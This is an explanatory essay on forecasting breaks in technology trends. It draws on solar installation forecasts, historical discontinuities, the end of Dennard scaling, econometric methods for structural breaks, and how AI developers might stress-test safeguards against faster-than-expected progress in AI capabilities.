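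Solar installations have now fallen too. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the IEA expects 547 GW in 2026, down 14% and the first fall in over a decade. The main cause is a change in China's electricity market that forces solar producers to sell at much lower prices. According to *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026), the research company had predicted a pullback in December 2025, but China slowed more than it expected. It cut its 2026 forecast from 649 GW in August to 584 GW in October and 556 GW at the end of November. Both organisations expect growth to resume in 2027, so it is too early to say whether the fall is a lasting break.

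A forecaster can be sure that a trend will end and still be right to predict that it will continue next year. Suppose growth has a 10% chance of stopping each year. The chance that it has stopped passes 50% only in the seventh year, so the median forecast should show growth until then. A forecaster who predicts a stop every year will be wrong nine times, on average, before being right.

Such mistakes harm people who plan around the forecasts. In *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*, Gabbatiss (2022) calculated that the latest revision alone added as much capacity as India's electricity system. A false plateau in AI, like the one in Ge and colleagues' S-curve, could lead people to delay safety measures because they think dangerous abilities are far off.

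### How often do technological trends break?

To estimate how common breaks are, the research group AI Impacts studied past technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends, including ship size, bridge length and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measures a jump by how many years early the progress arrived:

size of jump = (new value − last value) / past progress per year − years since the last value

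Suppose a record stood at 100 and had been rising by 2 a year. If it reaches 160 ten years later, that is 30 years of progress in 10, a jump of 20 years. The results were:

| What the trend contained at least once | Trends, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| A jump of 10 years or more | 20 |
| A jump of 100 years or more | 15 |
| A jump of 100 years or more, clearly outside the earlier trend | 12 |
| A sharp change in the rate of progress | 15 |

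With nuclear weapons, the energy released per weight of explosive jumped by about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. Neither of the two AI trends in the survey, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years.

The chance of a large, clear jump was about 0.1% a year, averaged over the trends' long histories. That rate is a poor guide to AI, because smaller breaks matter there. The survey's method would have missed the jump that came with reasoning models in 2024, because it was about 4 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 80 points for ten years of progress at the old pace.

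Changes in the rate of progress are a closer match for regime change. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that 14 of the 15 trends with such changes had at least one that coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which a material was known to superconduct rose by 0.41 degrees a year before scientists found a new family of superconductors in 1986, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. A jump may therefore signal faster progress, though Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

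AI Impacts (2019) started from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have progressed in jumps, not from a random sample, so its figures are at best upper limits for trends in general. The figures also depend on the curve chosen to represent the past. The Great Eastern, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

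In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged that 12 of them (24%) had a big discontinuity, and guessed that about 4 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. For technologies that have such a break, he put the chance of it happening in a given year at about 1%. He relied mostly on encyclopedia articles and his own judgement. One critic replied that the idea of a discontinuity is of little use, because with enough hindsight almost any development can look continuous to specialists, even if it surprised everyone else.

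Anyone who also watched technologies that had not yet taken the lead could have foreseen some of these breaks. Grace's example is the intercontinental missile. In the early 1950s planes held the speed record for carrying weapons across the Atlantic, but rockets were improving faster. An unpowered missile needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to get across, so the first to make the crossing was bound to break the record by a huge margin. An AI forecaster can similarly track methods that still do worse than the leading one but are improving faster.

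### The end of Dennard scaling

Computer chips provide an example of a break after decades of accurate predictions. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained how engineers could make transistors smaller without making chips hotter. The power a transistor uses when switching is roughly

P = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is how many times it switches per second. Suppose engineers make a transistor 30% shorter and narrower and lower the voltage by 30%. C and V both fall to 0.7 of their old values, and f can rise by a factor of 1/0.7. The new power is 0.7 × 0.7² × (1/0.7), or 0.49 of the old. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area and each uses half the power, so the chip runs faster without getting hotter.

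This stopped working in about 2005. At low voltages, transistors leak current even when they are off, so engineers could no longer reduce the voltage much. With V fixed, the new power per transistor is 0.7 × (1/0.7), the same as before, so twice as many transistors produce twice the heat. Intel had expected its Pentium 4 design to reach 10 gigahertz, but it stopped at 3.8. Clock speeds had risen about a hundredfold in the previous fifteen years and have less than doubled in the two decades since.

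The rising clock speeds gave little warning of this, but the physics did. Dennard's paper had already noted that leakage would not shrink along with the transistor. That showed there was a limit, though not when chipmakers would reach it. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing, so a forecaster who followed only that number would have seen no break.

### Scoring forecasts at turning points

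An average score can hide how a method does when conditions change. *Predicting relative forecasting performance* (Granziera and Sekhposyan, 2018) compared forecasts of US industrial production and inflation over about fifty years, from more than a hundred simple economic models and from benchmarks that used only a series' own past. The models were rarely better than the benchmarks overall, but in most cases they were better in turbulent times, such as recessions or periods of high uncertainty.

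Suppose nine quarters in ten are calm, and two methods have these average squared errors:

| | Calm quarters | Turbulent quarters | All quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 1.0 | 9.0 | 1.80 |
| Economic model | 1.4 | 5.0 | 1.76 |
| Benchmark when calm, model when turbulent | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.40 |

Overall the two methods look equally good, but switching between them reduces the error by about a fifth. Granziera and Sekhposyan tested a switching rule that used current conditions to predict which method would do better. It often improved accuracy considerably, especially for forecasts several months ahead. The rule needs a history with several turbulent periods, and AI forecasters have very little history of that kind.

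Turning points are a useful additional test of forecasters, alongside a score for the whole record that penalises false alarms. Scoring only at turning points would also be a mistake, because someone who had predicted a fall in solar installations every year since 2010 would get a perfect score for 2026.

In her review *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (2021), the economist Barbara Rossi concluded that a break in a model's parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for its relative accuracy to change. For example, a break may harm the naive forecast just as much and leave the model's advantage intact. She therefore recommends measuring accuracy over successive periods instead of relying on tests for breaks or on a single average.

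### How much old data to use

After a suspected break, a forecaster must decide how much of the old data to keep. In *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (2007), Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed that keeping some data from before a break can improve a forecast, because the extra data can reduce noise enough to outweigh the bias they add towards the previous regime.

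Suppose the best models' quarterly gains vary around their average with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a break two quarters ago changed that average. If a forecaster estimates the new average from the last n quarters, the expected squared error is

(size of the change × share of the data from before the break)² + 2² / n

The table compares three choices of n with the average of the three resulting forecasts:

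| Change in the average gain | Last 2 quarters | Last 4 | Last 8 | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 1 point | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| 3 points | 2.00 | 3.25 | 5.56 | 2.40 |

If the forecaster knew the size of the change, choosing a single window would sometimes be better than averaging. Without that knowledge, averaging is a good compromise, since it is the best of the four methods after a small change and second best in the other two cases. Pesaran and Timmermann recommended combining windows because the date and size of a break are usually hard to estimate.

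We can average METR's doubling times in the same way. At the paces measured since 2019, 2023 and 2024, the time horizon would double 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1 times in a year. The average is 2.9 doublings, or about 7.5-fold growth. Starting from the five-hour horizon of January 2026, that gives about 38 hours by the end of the year, compared with Cotra's forecast of 24 hours.

The range around a forecast should usually draw on a longer history than the forecast itself does, as Ng and Tambalotti's experiment with older data showed. People forecasting AI have no such history, so they have to base part of the range on something else, such as other technologies or explicit assumptions about future breaks.

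### Putting breaks into the forecast

A wide window allows only for the kinds of variation that have already occurred. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (2006), by Pesaran, Davide Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, presents a model that also allows for new breaks during the period being forecast. The model estimates what these breaks may look like from the size and timing of past ones. It predicted US Treasury bill rates better than a range of alternatives.

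A forecaster can do something similar with a few scenarios. Suppose a time horizon now doubles every 4 months. There is a 15% chance that halfway through the year it begins to double every 2 months, and a 15% chance that it begins to double only every 12. Either way, the first six months bring 1.5 doublings:

| Scenario | Probability | Doublings in the year | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
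| Slow-down | 15% | 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 | 4 times |
| No break | 70% | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 | 8 times |
| Speed-up | 15% | 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 | 22.6 times |

The median forecast is 8, the same as without an allowance for breaks, but the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile runs from 4 to 22.6. The average rises to 9.6 because the speed-up adds more than the slow-down subtracts.

With only these three outcomes, a break with a probability below 10% would not affect the range at all. Real forecasts also have ordinary errors. If these have a standard deviation of half a doubling, the results are:

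| Chance of each break | Median growth | 10–90% range | Chance of growing more than 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 5.1 to 12.5 | 2% |
| 5% | 8 | 4.8 to 13.7 | 6% |
| 15% | 8 | 4.1 to 20 | 14% |

The last column matters most to someone preparing safeguards. Allowing for breaks makes extreme growth about six times as likely but hardly moves the median. Giving each break a 5% chance barely changes the range but still nearly triples the probability of extreme growth, so a forecaster should publish that probability as well as the range.

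The 30% total chance of a break is an assumption, but it roughly matches the short history of AI. Epoch AI's index covers about five years, and progress clearly broke from its trend in one of them. Laplace's rule adds one to the count of years with a break and one to the count of years without, which gives 2 / 7, or 29%. If progress at Anthropic since late 2025 counts as a second break, the figure is 43%. The same history contains no slow-down, so the even split between the two kinds of break is purely a judgement.

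### Extending the trend or modelling its causes

A forecaster can model computing power, data and research labour, which drive the trend, instead of assuming how likely a break is. Unlike a trend line, such a model can estimate how much progress would slow if one of these stopped growing. Cotra's assumptions about Anthropic imply that better methods produce half to two-thirds of progress and growth in computing power produces the rest. If computing power stopped growing, progress would slow by at least a third to a half, and probably by more later on, because researchers need computing power to test new methods.

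Modelling causes is most useful for tasks that AI can't yet do, since those have no trend to extend. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI made this argument in a newsletter, where he gives several examples of failed extrapolation. The researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of AI's important abilities did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years, and extrapolated from their answers that reaching it would take a century or more.

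Erdil's own alternative starts from the human brain, which shows that human-level intelligence is possible with a known amount of computing power. The missing part is a good enough learning algorithm. He estimates that finding one would take at most 10⁴⁵ calculations, based on how much computation evolution could have used. AI research had so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰. He treats every power of ten in between as equally likely to be enough, and expects the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. That would cover 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten, giving a 16–20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, which gives about 10%, but adds that the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

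This estimate at least allows for abilities that no trend would reveal. But it depends heavily on treating the powers of ten as equally likely, and there is almost no evidence for that choice.

Causal models have often failed too. By Grace's account, physicists took the accepted theory of superconductivity to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin. In 1987 researchers found a material that superconducts above 90 kelvin. The New York Fed's analysis of house prices before 2008 also failed. Cotra thinks METR's findings point to much faster AI progress than most projections by outside researchers, including *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI speeding up its own development. For many years, extending the past trend with a ruler would have predicted solar growth better than the IEA did, even though the IEA had far more information about energy.

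For abilities that AI already has, the recent trend usually gives a better central forecast for the next year or so than reasoning from causes does. Causes are more informative about which breaks are possible and how large they could be. In 2025 the change in China's electricity market was a good reason to expect solar installations to fall, while the general idea that growth must end some day had not been a good reason in any earlier year.

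A partial understanding of the causes can also mislead. A forecaster may know exactly how many data centres companies plan to build but have no idea whether someone will invent a method that needs fewer of them.

### Decisions that do not wait for the record

Some decisions can allow for a possible break without a forecast of its timing. In early 2009, US regulators tested whether the country's 19 largest bank groups could survive a recession longer and deeper than most forecasters expected. In this harsher scenario, unemployment averaged 8.9% in 2009 and 10.3% in 2010. The regulators concluded that ten of the banks needed about $75 billion more capital in total, and the government promised to provide it if private investors did not.

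Actual unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, worse than in the harsh scenario, and 9.6% in 2010, better than in the scenario. The test was still useful, because the banks needed enough capital to get through a bad recession, not an accurate forecast of one. Potter adds that such tests are useful because a severe recession is less likely if banks can keep lending during one. He considers the programme a leading example of effective policy under uncertainty. But it came after the crisis had begun, when few people still needed persuading that banks could fail.

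AI developers could test their safeguards in the same way. In the worked example, a company that prepared only for the median would check whether its safeguards could handle a time horizon 8 times as long. A stress test would use a horizon 22.6 times as long, even though the company considered that outcome unlikely.

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold that the company can meet without waiting for a track record. According to Cotra, under the version in force since July 2026, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI's help with the research is a plausible cause. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, the company said that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on what it had observed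 from current models.

A few days earlier, Cotra had concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. If the policy had counted only observed progress, the company could have waited until that question was settled. Counting expected progress avoids this delay. If time horizons began to double every two months, for example, a company that took three months to confirm the change would by then have models with horizons 2.8 times as long.

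The disadvantage is that outsiders can't easily check what a company expects. A company could understate its expectations to avoid the consequences, or overstate them to impress investors. Independent evaluators with access to internal data could reduce this problem by publishing their own expectations.

Acting on expectations also means sometimes acting on a false alarm. Suppose stronger safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent $200 million of harm if progress has really sped up. The safeguards are worth buying if the probability of a speed-up is above 10 / 200, or 5%. In the earlier example of a detector with a 38% false-alarm rate, an alarm raised that probability to 21%. The company should therefore act, although about four alarms in five would be false. If the safeguards cost $50 million, the required probability would be 25%, and the same alarm would not justify them.

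This calculation leaves out the damage that false alarms do to later warnings. If each false alarm made a tenth of the staff who still took alarms seriously stop doing so, only about two-thirds would still respond after four. A company can limit this damage by starting with measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as extra testing or closer monitoring, and waiting for stronger evidence before taking expensive ones, such as delaying a release. It can also state the probability each time, because a warning of a 20% chance is not wrong just because nothing happens. If it instead predicts every year that "progress will level off next year" and is wrong each time, people have good reason to stop listening.
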